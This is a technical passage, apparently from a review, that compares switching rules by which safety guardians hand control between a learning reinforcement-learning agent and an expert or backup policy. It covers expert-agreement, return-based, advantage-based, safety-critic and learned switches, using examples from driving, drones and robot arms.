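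The right threshold also depends on the units. If an engineer measures steering in degrees, from −40 to 40, instead of from −1 to 1, all densities become 40 times smaller. With η still at 0.05 and σ = 0.1, which is now 4 degrees, the largest accepted deviation falls from 11.8 degrees to 4.7. With σ = 0.3, or 12 degrees, the switch rejects every action. An engineer who copies 0.05 from one vehicle to another therefore has to check the units too. A limit expressed in standard deviations would avoid this problem.

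A good expert takes a lot of training. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, still used the statistical switch, with a threshold of 0.05, to stand in for a human supervisor in simulator tests. Their expert needed 20 million steps of training, 500 times as many as the 40,000 for each agent it supervised. It reached its destination in about 80% of episodes and crashed in about 10%. An expert trained by trial and error also crashes while it learns, so the guardian reduces crashes overall only if the expert can learn in a simulator or supervise many agents.

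To test weaker experts, Peng and colleagues used two versions of their expert from earlier in its training, with success rates of 60% and 30%. Agents with weaker experts had more collisions during training and earned lower returns. This is expected, since a weaker expert makes more mistakes after taking over and is also worse at judging the agent's actions. Peng and colleagues suggest that an immature expert takes over so erratically that it disrupts the agent's exploration.

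Xue and colleagues repeated the test with experts of high, medium and low performance. With the medium and low experts, the expert's returns clearly limited those of agents trained by Expert Guided Policy Optimization. The intervention rate also stayed high throughout training, because the expert took over whenever the agent acted differently, even if the agent's action was better. On three simpler movement tasks, the method did best of all on a pendulum but had difficulty with a hopping robot and a walking one.

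They also proved that the return under a closely related switch can't exceed the expert's return plus an allowance that grows with the variety of the expert's actions. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is usually so large that this limit is uninformative. For example, if the reward is at most 1 per step, the expert drives half the time and the term for variety equals 1, the allowance is about 7,100, but no discounted return can exceed 100. The evidence that a weak expert holds the agent back therefore comes from the experiments.

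Xue and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car behind a slow vehicle. The agent proposes to overtake, but a cautious expert would almost always stay behind. The statistical switch rejects the manoeuvre every time, so the agent never completes it or learns that overtaking would have got it there sooner. They instead judge the agent's action by its likely return, so the agent may overtake if the expert could not do much better.

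## Switching on predicted return or predicted harm

A switch can also predict what will follow from the agent's action, without asking whether an expert would have chosen it. Xue and colleagues do this in Teacher-Student Shared Control, a training method in which the teacher is the expert and the student is the agent. Their switch compares two expected returns. V(s) is the return if the expert drives from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the return if the agent takes action a now and the expert drives from the next step on. The basic form of the switch is

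T(s) = 1 if V(s) − (average of Q(s, a) over the agent's possible actions) > ε, otherwise 0

The expert takes over only if one step by the agent would lower the expected return by more than ε.

### Overtaking a slow vehicle

In the overtaking example, suppose the expected return is 60 if the car stays behind the slow vehicle, as the expert would, and ε is 1.2, the value Xue and colleagues used for driving. The agent starts to pull out. If the expert took control after that one step, it would steer back into the lane, and the detour would reduce the return by perhaps 0.3 points. This is less than ε, so the agent keeps control, and the next comparison starts from the car's new position. Once the car has reached the free lane, even the cautious expert would drive on at full speed, so the expected return may rise to 75. But if another car is already alongside, pulling out would cause a crash,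 so Q drops to perhaps 5 and the expert takes over.

The statistical switch rejects the manoeuvre in both cases, so it forbids the safe overtake along with the dangerous one.

The return-based switch can also raise false alarms. Q estimates the return if the expert drives after the agent's next step. If the agent can steer through a narrow gap but the expert can't, Q predicts a crash and the expert takes over unnecessarily.

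The switch has to learn Q from experience. Xue and colleagues let the expert drive for 50,000 steps before the agent starts, adding random noise to the expert's actions so that the car also gets into situations the expert would normally avoid. Ten neural networks with different starting weights learn Q from the same data, and the switch uses the average of their estimates. It also gives the expert control when the variance of the estimates exceeds 2.5 (a standard deviation of about 1.6 points), which suggests that the training data contains little about the situation.

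### Comparing the guarantees

Xue and colleagues proved a lower limit on the return of the guarded car. When the expert drives, the car loses nothing compared with the expert. When the agent drives, the switch has checked that the step costs at most ε. With discounting, the losses over a whole drive add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), so

return of the guarded car ≥ return of the expert − ε / (1 − γ)

The corresponding limit for a switch that checks agreement with the expert has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. Such a switch restricts how much the agent's actions differ from the expert's, but even a small difference may leave the car in a worse position for the rest of the drive, so the proof has to allow for a long series of losses after every step. The return-based limit avoids the second factor of (1 − γ) because Q already includes those later losses.

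The two factors are 100 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99, and 1,000 and 1,000,000 when γ = 0.999. In the earlier example, where the reward was at most 1 per step, the agreement-based limit allowed a difference of about 7,100. With ε = 1.2, the return-based limit allows 120, which also guarantees nothing because the highest possible discounted return is 100. With ε = 0.1, it would allow a loss of only 10 points.

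The comparison of factors also leaves out an advantage of the agreement-based switch. The return-based proof assumes that Q is exact, while the agreement-based switch needs only the action probabilities that the expert's network outputs.

A limit on lost return does not prevent harm either. If a crash reduces the return by 60 points, an action with a 2% risk of crashing lowers the expected return by 1.2 points, so a switch with a limit above 1.2 allows it. An agent that takes that risk on 50 steps has about a 64% chance of crashing.

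Xue and colleagues handle this by subtracting w points for each safety violation before they calculate V and Q. The cost then has an upper limit:

cost of the guarded car ≤ cost of the expert + ε / (w · (1 − γ)) + (return of the guarded car − return of the expert) / w

With w = 20 and ε = 1.2, the middle term allows six extra collisions. The last term allows one more for every 20 points by which the guarded car outperforms the expert, so an agent that drives better may also crash more. Raising w tightens both terms but makes the switch more cautious.

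### Results with strong, medium and weak experts

Xue and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive with the same three experts they had used to test Expert Guided Policy Optimization. They set the thresholds so that the expert would drive on fewer than 5% of steps on average. They ran each method with four random seeds and reported the results as learning curves.

Agents trained with the return-based switch reached a similar return with all three experts within 200,000 steps, and outperformed the weaker experts. Agents trained with Expert Guided Policy Optimization or Importance Advising did not. In Importance Advising, an older method, the expert takes over when the values of its possible actions differ widely, because the choice of action then matters most. The return-based switch also led to fewer safety violations during training than either alternative.

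The return-based switch's intervention rate fell quickly once the agent began to drive, unlike the statistical switch's, so its better safety record didn't come from intervening more. Some of the improvement may have come from agents that learned faster, but Xue and colleagues' method performed poorly when they gave it an agreement-based switch. Removing the penalty for interventions or the group of ten networks also hurt performance, while changing the variance threshold made little difference.

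The statistical switch did especially badly with an expert whose choices varied little, because it rejected too many of the agent's actions. The return-based switch doesn't use the expert's action probabilities, and it worked with experts trained with three different methods.

### Risk relative to the backup policy

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, predict harm directly. Let P(s, a) be the probability of a failure, with later failures discounted, if the agent takes action a now and the backup policy acts from then on. Let P(s, backup) be the same probability if the backup policy acts immediately. Their switch, part of a method named SAILR, is

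T(s, a) = 1 if P(s, a) − P(s, backup) > η, otherwise 0

The difference is the action's advantage, a reinforcement learning term for how an action compares with what a given policy would do. Here, a positive advantage means the action is more dangerous.

If P is exact and η is 0, the guarded system is at least as safe as the backup policy would be alone. The backup policy has to be safe only from the states in which episodes start, not from every state the agent might reach. In general, the limit is

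risk of the guarded system ≤ estimated risk of the backup policy at the start + (η + σ) / (1 − γ)

where σ allows for estimates of P that are too low. With γ = 0.99, η and σ together have to be less than 0.01, or the limit exceeds 1 and says nothing. Two of the switches in the experiments had thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2, so their good results do not follow from this guarantee.

The agent trains as if every intervention ended the episode with a penalty. It receives no reward while the backup policy acts, so it can't gain from provoking takeovers. This training also guarantees that an agent that has almost solved the training task will be almost as safe when it later acts without the guardian as it is with it.

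This safety can reduce the return, because the agent never explores beyond an intervention. The loss is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy would trigger the switch, plus a term for incomplete training. If that probability is 1% and γ is 0.99, the first term is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

The second guarantee requires the switch to allow at least one action in every state. Suppose the agent earns 1 point by entering a state where every action triggers a takeover and a penalty of 0.5. The agent learns to enter because the reward exceeds the penalty, and without the guardian it goes into danger. The advantage rule avoids this problem as long as the agent can take the same actions as the backup policy, because the safest available action is then never riskier than the backup policy's own choice.

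### Tests of the advantage rule

Wagener and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots. The first earned rewards for moving fast around a circle with a radius of 5, but was not allowed to go more than 2.5 to either side of the centre. Its backup policy braked. The second was the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range.

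SAILR was compared with three methods that build a limit on violations into the agent's training objective. On the first robot, SAILR achieved higher return and was safer both during and after training. On the half-cheetah, its agents committed violations orders of magnitude less often during training, and their final return was comparable to that of one of the other methods.

A simpler switch on the half-cheetah predicted the height only one step ahead. It prevented every violation in training, but the agents were consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that this switch left some states without an allowed action. Agents trained with a switch that predicted 16 steps ahead and used the advantage rule were also safe without it.

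Errors in the model of motion had a large effect. One model of the first robot assumed half its true mass. It predicts a stopping distance of about 1 from top speed, but the real distance is about 2, so the switch intervenes too late. When the cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, violations kept accumulating and the agent's training became unstable.

Far fewer violations occurred when the cost started to rise at a distance of 0.5 from the forbidden area. A person chose this safety margin, much like the threshold in a distance rule. Without it, only the version with an exact model combined a high return with safe training. A neural network trained on 10 million state-action examples did not. The good results therefore depend partly on a hand-written rule inside the learned switch.

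### A fixed threshold on predicted harm

A safety critic is a value function that estimates the chance of a future failure. The simplest way to use one is to hand over control when its estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine this switch with a learned backup policy. Their critic learns from the relation

R(s, a) = 1 if s is a failure, otherwise γ_risk · (average of R at the next step)

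R(s, a) is the estimated risk and γ_risk is a separate discount factor. The critic predicts risk for the guarded system, including future interventions.

The discount factor γ_risk and the threshold determine how early the switch acts. If a crash is certain in k steps, the risk is γ_risk^k. With γ_risk = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3, the switch triggers 5 steps before the crash, when the risk is 0.33. With γ_risk = 0.9, it triggers 11 steps before. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ_risk is too high, the critic estimates high risk in so many states that it no longer separates safe states from dangerous ones.

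The fixed threshold and the advantage rule can lead to opposite decisions, as in these invented cases:

| Situation | Risk if the backup policy acts now | Risk if the agent acts first | Advantage rule, η = 0.08 | Fixed threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent swerves on an empty road | 0.01 | 0.20 | Backup policy acts | Agent acts |
| The agent steers out of a skid | 0.90 | 0.70 | Agent acts | Backup policy acts |

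In the skid, the fixed threshold gives control to a backup policy that will probably fail, even though the agent has found something better. Wagener and colleagues make this argument for the advantage rule. But that rule can miss gradual dangers because it compares each action only with the backup policy's prospects at that moment. If ten actions in a row each raise the risk by 0.05, none exceeds 0.08, yet the total risk rises by 0.5. If the risk started at zero, the fixed threshold would trigger at the seventh action.

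A safety critic needs examples of failures to learn from. Thananjeyan and colleagues collect them before the agent starts training, for instance by steering a simulated robot toward the nearest obstacle. In a task where a robot arm has to lift one block without toppling others, they used 20,000 recorded steps, although 1,000 were enough for good results. The method performed much worse without this preparation. Performance fell much less when the critic and backup policy stopped learning during the agent's training.

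When the backup policy replaces an action, the agent's training data still list the action the agent proposed, together with what happened next. The agent can then learn which proposals lead to a takeover. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

### Recovery RL against other methods

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five others in six simulated tasks. The others trained a single policy both to do the task and to avoid violations, and four of them used the same safety critic. The comparison therefore mainly tested whether it is better to hand over control or to change the agent's objective. The measure was

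(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

over the whole of training. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method. It did about three times as well in a test with a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles.

The ratio does not show the number of violations. For example, a method with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, and so does one with 1,099 successes and 99 violations. But the separate counts support the result. Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations in the block-lifting task, though it had fewer successes than the next best method when the task included a moving obstacle.

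In most tasks, the backup policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the switch had detected the danger but either acted too late or handed control to a backup policy that failed. The quality of the backup policy mattered in the block-lifting tasks, where one that planned several steps ahead with a learned model did far better than one that chose actions directly, although both used the same kind of critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

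### Predicting the next few steps

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a learned model that simulates the agent's next few steps. The switch hands control to a backup policy if the discounted sum of predicted failures exceeds a threshold. The backup policy learns in advance from demonstrations of how to recover from dangerous situations.

They tested the method on four simulated tasks for a robot arm that had already learned to do them moderately well. They also replaced one part at a time, using Recovery RL's critic as the predictor in one version and a planning algorithm as the backup policy in another. The table shows how many episodes ended in a failure during a million steps of further training:

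| Task | Full method | With Recovery RL's critic | With planning as the backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck without leaving the work area | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Hit a ball into a goal without leaving the work area | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Recovery RL's critic led to 14% to 92% more failures. The difference was largest with the rolling ball, where the choice of backup policy mattered even more. In the vase task, the full method's results varied so much between runs that its lead may be due to chance.

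The full method reduced failures by 44% on average compared with training without a guardian. Li and colleagues also compared it with three methods that limit violations through the agent's objective. All the agents started from the same trained policy, but the guarded agents ended with 2 to 12 times the return of the best of the three methods. Li and colleagues think the other methods' objectives pull the agent away from what it has already learned.

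On a real robot arm, the guardian reduced failures by 73% over 50 training episodes per task. The return after training was 385 with the guardian and 308 without it in one task, 639 with and 616 without in another, and 364 and 369 in the third. These differences are small compared with the variation in the results, so the evidence for fewer failures is stronger than the evidence for better performance. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all the demonstrations, including the failures.

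The agent can also learn to stay in states from which its backup policy usually succeeds, as in *SafeExplorer* (2026). On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable backup policy, 91.3% of takeovers ended without a failure, compared with 70.4% without this training. On two other robots, the backup policy was already reliable, and the training barely changed its success rate. Takeovers were also 2.1 to 4.2 times rarer across the three robots. These figures come from one run per robot and method, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

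### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

A switch based on a safety critic can also use a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it, just as rules based on a model of motion can require a wider margin before returning control. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert tested this on a simulated drone and a cart that balances a pole in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025). The agent had to learn to reach any requested position, while a backup policy trained beforehand kept the system stable.

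Their measure of risk is the number of steps the backup policy would need to reach a calm state, such as a nearly upright pole. The critic learns this from a reward of 1 for every step in a calm state. If the backup policy needs T steps to get there and then stays, its return is

x = γ^T / (1 − γ)

so T = log((1 − γ) · x) / log γ. With γ = 0.99, a return of 50 corresponds to about 69 steps. The critic predicts a range of outcomes, and the switch uses the average of the worst 10%. A second critic predicts how close the system will come to its limits, and the risk jumps to its maximum if the margin is too small.

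For the cart, the backup policy took over when the risk exceeded 70 steps and returned control when it fell to 30. Setting both thresholds to 30 prevented every mistake, but the agent reached few of its goals. Setting both to 70 let it reach more but was disastrous for safety. Using 70 and 30 gave the best compromise. On the drone, however, equal thresholds were safest, and a gap between them seemed to make control less stable.

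The guardian greatly reduced mistakes compared with an agent that trained alone, but did not eliminate them. The worst runs had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps on the cart and 7 in a million steps on the drone, while some runs had none. On the cart, the guarded agent reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for the unguarded agent, partly because the guardian kept the cart away from goals near the end of the track. On the drone, the two agents did about equally well.

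All the mistakes on the cart with thresholds of 70 and 30 happened after the backup policy had taken over. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the switch acted too late. This may be because the switch decides whether to take over by estimating the risk of the backup policy's action, not the risk of the action the agent proposes. The agent can therefore take a dangerous action before the switch responds on the next step. Recovery RL checks the agent's proposed action, so it can block a dangerous one before it happens.

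### Unfamiliar states and missing rewards

The number of mistakes on the cart depended heavily on the backup policy's earlier training. One backup policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while another led to more than 25 in the worst run. In a typical failure, the critic's networks disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that they had been trained on little data from those states. The agent pursues different goals from the backup policy, so it tends to enter states that the backup policy has rarely visited, where the switch depends on the critic's estimates but they are least reliable.

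Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose including this disagreement in the switch, as Teacher-Student Shared Control already does, and continuing to train the backup policy while the agent explores. *SEVI* (2026) also hands over control if an action is too risky or too unfamiliar to its safety critic. Its backup policy learns from recordings of people steering the robot back to safety, because with trial and error on the real robot, mistakes close to a failure could cause damage. But the reward for this training counts only the predicted risk, not its uncertainty, so the backup policy has to rely on staying close to the recorded actions to avoid unfamiliar states.

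The return-based switch also needs a reward signal, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work without one. Rewarding a simulated car for progress toward its destination is easy, but scoring considerate driving is much harder. They suggest substituting rewards from methods that let an agent discover skills on its own. A switch based on predicted harm needs only a record of which states count as failures, although someone still has to define them. The statistical switch needs neither a reward nor a failure record, which is why Expert Guided Policy Optimization could also train agents without driving rewards.

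## Switches trained by reinforcement learning, compared with fixed rules

A guardian can also learn the switching decision by trial and error. The switch has its own reward and chooses between leaving the agent in control and handing over to the backup policy. If the agent and the backup policy stay fixed, any difference between two guardians must come from their switches. The simulated-driving comparison by Peng and colleagues could not isolate the switch because each switch also affected what the agent learned.

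### A parachute for a drone in the wind

Lazarus and colleagues trained a switch for their drone with the parachute. The drone had to follow a four-waypoint route inside a box of permitted airspace, and random winds pushed it out of the box in about a quarter of unguarded flights.

The switch receives one of three rewards at each step:

- 0 while the drone stays inside the box
- −α for deploying the parachute
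- −1 for leaving the box

The penalty α sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose the drone is at the last step where the parachute can still keep it inside the box. If the drone would otherwise leave with probability p, waiting carries an expected penalty of p and deploying carries a penalty of α. The best switch therefore deploys the parachute when p is greater than α. With α = 0.1, it deploys when the risk of leaving is above 10%.

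The simulator tracks more than 250 variables, but the switch uses only nine: the distance to the edge of the box in three directions, the drone's speed in three directions, the wind speed in two, and whether the parachute is already out. It estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of these inputs:

Q(s, a) = θ₁·φ₁(s) + θ₂·φ₂(s) + … + θ₉·φ₉(s)

Here φ₁ to φ₉ are the inputs, and each of the two actions has its own weights θ. The switch chooses the action with the higher value. After each training step, the learning method adjusts the weights to bring Q(s, a) closer to the reward just received plus γ times the higher of the two values in the next state. Lazarus and colleagues chose a weighted sum because engineers can check it, while a deep neural network is hard to verify.

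Reinforcement learning usually starts with random weights and occasionally tries random actions. This works badly with a parachute, because one random deployment ends the mission. If 1% of actions are random and half of those deploy the parachute, a flight of 1,000 steps has a 0.7% chance of avoiding a random deployment. In the first attempts, the parachute opened in every episode, so the switch had no completed missions to learn from.

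Lazarus and colleagues solved this problem with a hand-written rule that deploys the parachute when the nearest edge is within a distance δ. They recorded flights that used this rule, fitted the switch's starting weights to the recordings, and then trained the switch on its own flights. In the final test, they compared the trained switch with the same rule.

They varied δ for the rule and α for the learned switch, and plotted both operating curves. At the same rate of parachute deployments, the learned switch kept the drone inside the box more often. They published the curves without the underlying numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

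### Better inputs or better learning

The distance rule used one measurement, while the learned switch also used velocity and wind. Part of the learned switch's advantage may therefore come from the extra inputs rather than from learning.

The formula for Q makes this easier to see. Suppose the drone is flying straight toward one side of the box at distance d, with speed v and a tailwind u. The weighted sum for deploying the parachute exceeds the one for continuing when

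d < c₀ + c₁·v + c₂·u

where c₀, c₁ and c₂ depend on the weights. This is a distance rule whose threshold grows with speed and wind. With c₀ = 2 metres, c₁ = 1.5 seconds and c₂ = 1 second, the parachute opens 2 metres from the edge if the drone is hovering in still air. At 8 metres per second with a tailwind of 5, it opens at 19 metres. An engineer could write the same formula by hand and find the three numbers by testing different values in the simulator. Comparing the learned switch with that rule would show how much the learning contributed, but Lazarus and colleagues did not make this comparison.

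A weighted sum also cannot take account of the angle between the drone's velocity and the direction of the nearest edge, although Lazarus and colleagues expected it to. The angle depends on products of the inputs, and a weighted sum only adds them. Flying east therefore changes the estimated danger by the same amount whether the nearest edge is to the east or to the west. This may matter little on one short route, but it would matter for a switch that has to work on any route.

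The simulated parachute's drag also only slowed the descent. A real parachute drifts with the wind, which could carry the drone out of the box even after a timely takeover. Both switches benefited from this simplification.

### A decision tree that beat two neural networks

In the Delft University of Technology student project *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, Bakos gave the hand-written and learned switches the same inputs. Each switch decides whether a person or an automated system drives a simulated car. Either driver can become unfit, for example because the person is tired or a sensor has failed. The switch can suggest a handover, enforce one, stop the car at the roadside or do nothing.

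The hand-written switch was a decision tree. It suggests a handover when the current driver will soon be unfit and the other is fit, and enforces it once the person agrees. If no safe handover is possible, it stops the car. The learned switches were two deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. One was a basic version and the other had two common extensions. Each switch controlled 5,000 test episodes:

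| Switch | Episodes with an accident | Episodes driven to the end | Enforced handovers to the person that had approval | Emergency stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.3% | 17.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Basic network | 17.9% | 6.4% | 22% | 81% |
| Extended network | 2.6% | 0.1% | 58% | 57% |

The decision tree had half as many accidents as the better network, a difference far too large to be chance. The extended network also reached the end of only 4 episodes in 5,000. It apparently avoided most accidents by stopping the car, often without good reason.

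Bakos tried more than 200 training runs with different rewards and concluded that an intuitive reward function was not enough to produce a good switch. But the decision tree also earned more reward than the networks did under their own reward function, so training had failed to find a better policy that was available. A different learning method might have done better with the same rewards.

The simulation was also unusually easy for a hand-written switch. Apart from sudden system failures, the inputs gave the exact number of steps until each driver would become fit or unfit, which no real car can measure. Bakos expects that with noisy inputs the decision tree would fail badly and a well-trained network would cope better, but did not test this.

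Even a successful learning method may produce something that a person could have written. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) mixed two controllers on a small physical car instead of switching between them. A neural network steered from camera images, and the other controller followed the lane markings using conventional image processing. When the two disagreed by more than a set amount, the car used a fixed mix of 80% of the network's steering and 20% of the other controller's, which a person had chosen by trial and error.

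At the highest speed tested, 0.65 metres per second, the learned mix left the track 3 times in ten laps, less often than the fixed mix. It stayed close to the fixed mix's 80% and 20% in bends and moved to 95% and 5% on straights. An engineer could now write this as a rule with two cases, although it took reinforcement learning to find the one for straights.

### Rewarding the use of the agent

Miller and colleagues compared a trained switch with a stronger fixed rule, which gives the guardian control if the agent's reachable set contains an unsafe state. They measured the share of time each switch left the agent in control.

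Each scenario has a leader and one or more followers, and the guardian must keep the followers from getting too close to the leader. In the cruise-control scenario, the agent either accelerates fully or brakes fully, while the backup policy adjusts the speed smoothly. The other scenarios involve a vehicle following a leader in circles, the same task with an obstacle, an aircraft flying among buildings, and a formation of four followers.

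The trained switch received 1 point for every step with the agent in control and a large penalty for an unsafe state. It was a neural network with two hidden layers. Miller and colleagues tested it after each of 20 rounds of training and chose the best-performing version among those that had stayed safe.

They then ran 100 trials of each scenario with randomly varied conditions, and neither switch had a safety failure. The decision times come from a separate test.

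| Scenario | Agent in control, trained switch | Agent in control, reachability rule | Time per decision, trained switch | Time per decision, reachability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% | 3.6 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Vehicle following a leader | 56.6% | 7.4% | 3.3 ms | 40 ms |
| Vehicle with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% | 3.4 ms | 97 ms |
| Aircraft | 89.0% | 48.1% | 3.8 ms | 193 ms |
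| Fleet of four | 46.8% | 53.8% | 6.2 ms | 876 ms |

The trained switch used the agent far more in three scenarios and less in the other two. It also decided faster in all five, because the reachability rule has to recalculate its set of possible states at every decision, which took almost a second for the fleet.

Except in cruise control, the reachability rule checked only for unsafe states. It had no safety violations in those tests, but the counterexamples to lookahead show that this check does not guarantee safety. In cruise control, the rule used a recoverable set, which provably keeps the system within the safety limit if the system starts inside the set and the model and calculations are correct. In a separate test of three cruise-control variations, the rule broke the limit in one, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

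Giving the agent control more of the time does not necessarily improve task performance. Miller and colleagues also trained switches with a reward for keeping the follower in a zone behind the leader. In cruise control, the switch trained this way used the agent only 5.6% of the time, but the follower's average distance from the leader was 11.6, close to the 12.3 with the switch that used the agent 65.3% of the time. If the backup policy can do the task well, as it could here, a high share of agent control has little value in itself.

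### A theorem about the best possible switch

Miller and colleagues chose the penalty so that, in theory, no unsafe switch can earn more than a safe one. Suppose the system has n states and no randomness, and the switch always makes the same choice in the same state. If r_max is the highest reward for one step, the penalty for an unsafe state is

penalty = −r_max / (γⁿ · (1 − γ))

The argument for this penalty is as follows:

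1. The rewards from a whole run add up to at most r_max/(1 − γ).
2. An unsafe run must reach its first unsafe state in fewer than n steps. Otherwise it would have returned to an earlier state, and from there it would repeat the same safe loop forever.
3. Discounting therefore reduces the penalty by a factor greater than γⁿ, so the penalty still outweighs all the rewards together.
4. An unsafe switch always has a negative total, while a safe switch has a total of at least zero. If any safe switch exists, the one with the highest total is safe.

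The exact penalty can be impractically large. Cruise control has four state variables. Dividing each into only ten levels gives 10,000 states, and with γ = 0.995, the value used in training, the penalty would be about 10²⁴. Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of an episode, which was 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the other scenarios, giving penalties of about 424 and 1,485. But a switch that lets the system drift into danger after the last step of the episode receives no penalty.

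The theorem applies to the switch with the highest possible total, which training a neural network may not find. The table contains direct evidence that training did not find it. With the obstacle, the reachability rule used the agent 77.9% of the time without a failure in the trials, while the trained switch used it only 52.5% of the time. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the trained switch was not optimal there.

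A network that falls short of the optimum may also be unsafe. Suppose episodes start in different positions, and a switch fails in one episode out of 1,000, near the end of the 400 steps. By then, discounting has reduced the penalty of 1,485 to about 200, so the failures lower the average score by 0.2 points per episode. Leaving the agent in control for one extra step at the start of every episode adds 1 point. Training would then favour the switch that occasionally fails over one that is always safe but uses the agent for one fewer step.

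In their version of the theorem for systems with randomness, Miller and colleagues divide the penalty by the probability of the least likely path. If that probability were one in 1,000, the penalty would rise to about 1.5 million. Even then, the theorem would not apply to a network that had not reached the optimum.

### How much 100 clean trials can exclude

The trained switch has no safety guarantee, so the evidence for its safety is its test record. A switch that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of completing 100 independent trials without a failure.

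| True failure rate | Chance of 100 trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. A switch with a 1% failure rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of passing all 100. Ruling out failure rates above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about 3 million.

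The five scenarios provide 500 trials without a failure, which puts the average failure rate of the five trained switches below about 0.6%. One switch's rate could still be several times the average. The trials also provide no evidence about conditions outside the range the researchers varied. The same arithmetic applies to the reachability rule wherever it lacked a valid proof.

### A switch that adapts to the driver

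A fixed gap rule takes over at the same distance whether the agent is an expert or a beginner. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a highway guardian that estimates how well the particular agent it supervises would handle the situation.

Every 0.75 seconds, the guardian simulates up to 1,200 possible continuations, each up to 9 seconds long. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries actions in simulation and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. The agent's own driving comes first, and the search explores other actions more if the agent seems likely to crash. Each simulated step without a collision earns 5 points, and everything after a collision earns nothing. The guardian takes over if

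(expected points with the best other action) − (expected points with the agent's action) > 1

With the discount factor of 0.95, a collision after 4.5 seconds carries a penalty of about 19.5 points. The guardian therefore takes over if another action would lower the chance of such a collision by more than about 5 percentage points. Like the advantage rule of Wagener and colleagues, it compares the agent's action with the alternatives, so it doesn't take over if those are just as dangerous.

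Cao and colleagues compared it with two fixed rules in simulated traffic with deliberately aggressive drivers. One rule brakes hard when the gap is shorter than the safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The other also considers changing lanes, but assumes the worst about the surrounding vehicles. One agent only followed the car ahead, and the other drove more like a person and changed lanes. Each guardian handled 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds:

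| Agent and permitted manoeuvres | Collisions, fixed rule | Collisions, adaptive guardian | Interventions per 1,000 km, fixed rule | Interventions per 1,000 km, adaptive guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following agent, braking only | 61 | 54 | 92.6 | 58.3 |
| Car-following agent, braking and lane changes | 66 | 43 | 96.3 | 51.0 |
| Human-like agent, braking and lane changes | 106 | 78 | 167.7 | 80.5 |

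The adaptive guardian had fewer collisions and 37% to 52% fewer interventions. The difference between 61 and 54 collisions could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are each slightly more than two standard errors, so they are probably real. The car was also about 5% faster on average with the adaptive guardian.

The two guardians also acted differently after a takeover, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the switch. In the second test, the adaptive guardian made about 340 lane changes, compared with about 6 for the fixed rule that could change lanes. When both guardians could only brake, the fixed rule always braked hard, while the adaptive guardian could brake gently to avoid being hit from behind. Some or all of the reduction in collisions may come from the adaptive guardian's better manoeuvres rather than its switch.

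The guardian intervenes less often partly because of its design. Cao and colleagues let it act only when the gap is already shorter than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, and the search then determines whether a takeover is necessary. The guardian therefore cannot intervene at a larger gap than the fixed rule would, even if the search predicts a collision.

The simulation also suited the search because the guardian predicted the surrounding cars' behaviour using the same standard mathematical driver models that controlled them. Each car's model settings were chosen at random, and the guardian estimated them from observation. Real drivers may behave in ways that no setting of these models describes.

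### The price of an intervention

The drone's switch pays once for a parachute and never has to decide when to return control. A guardian with a two-way switch can pay for every step of an intervention instead. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, train a switch whose objective is to minimise

(cost of safety violations) + c · (number of intervention steps)

with later steps discounted. The switch receives the actions proposed by both the agent and the backup policy. In theory, it should intervene whenever doing so reduces the expected future cost by more than c, and return control as soon as this is no longer true. A higher c makes interventions rarer, much as a higher α does for the parachute.

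Mguni and colleagues proved that a learning method based on comparing these two expected costs converges to the best solution for a given agent. In practice, training became unstable when they learned the switch and the cost estimates at the same time. They therefore trained the switch as a separate policy that outputs 0 or 1, a setup the proof does not cover.

In two of the tests, the agent stayed fixed. One agent used Dijkstra's algorithm to find the shortest route through a network of points, without accounting for which points were dangerous. The other had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety. With the guardian, both still completed their tasks and avoided the danger. These tests show that a learned guardian can make an unsafe agent safe without retraining it, although the backup policy was learned as well as the switch.

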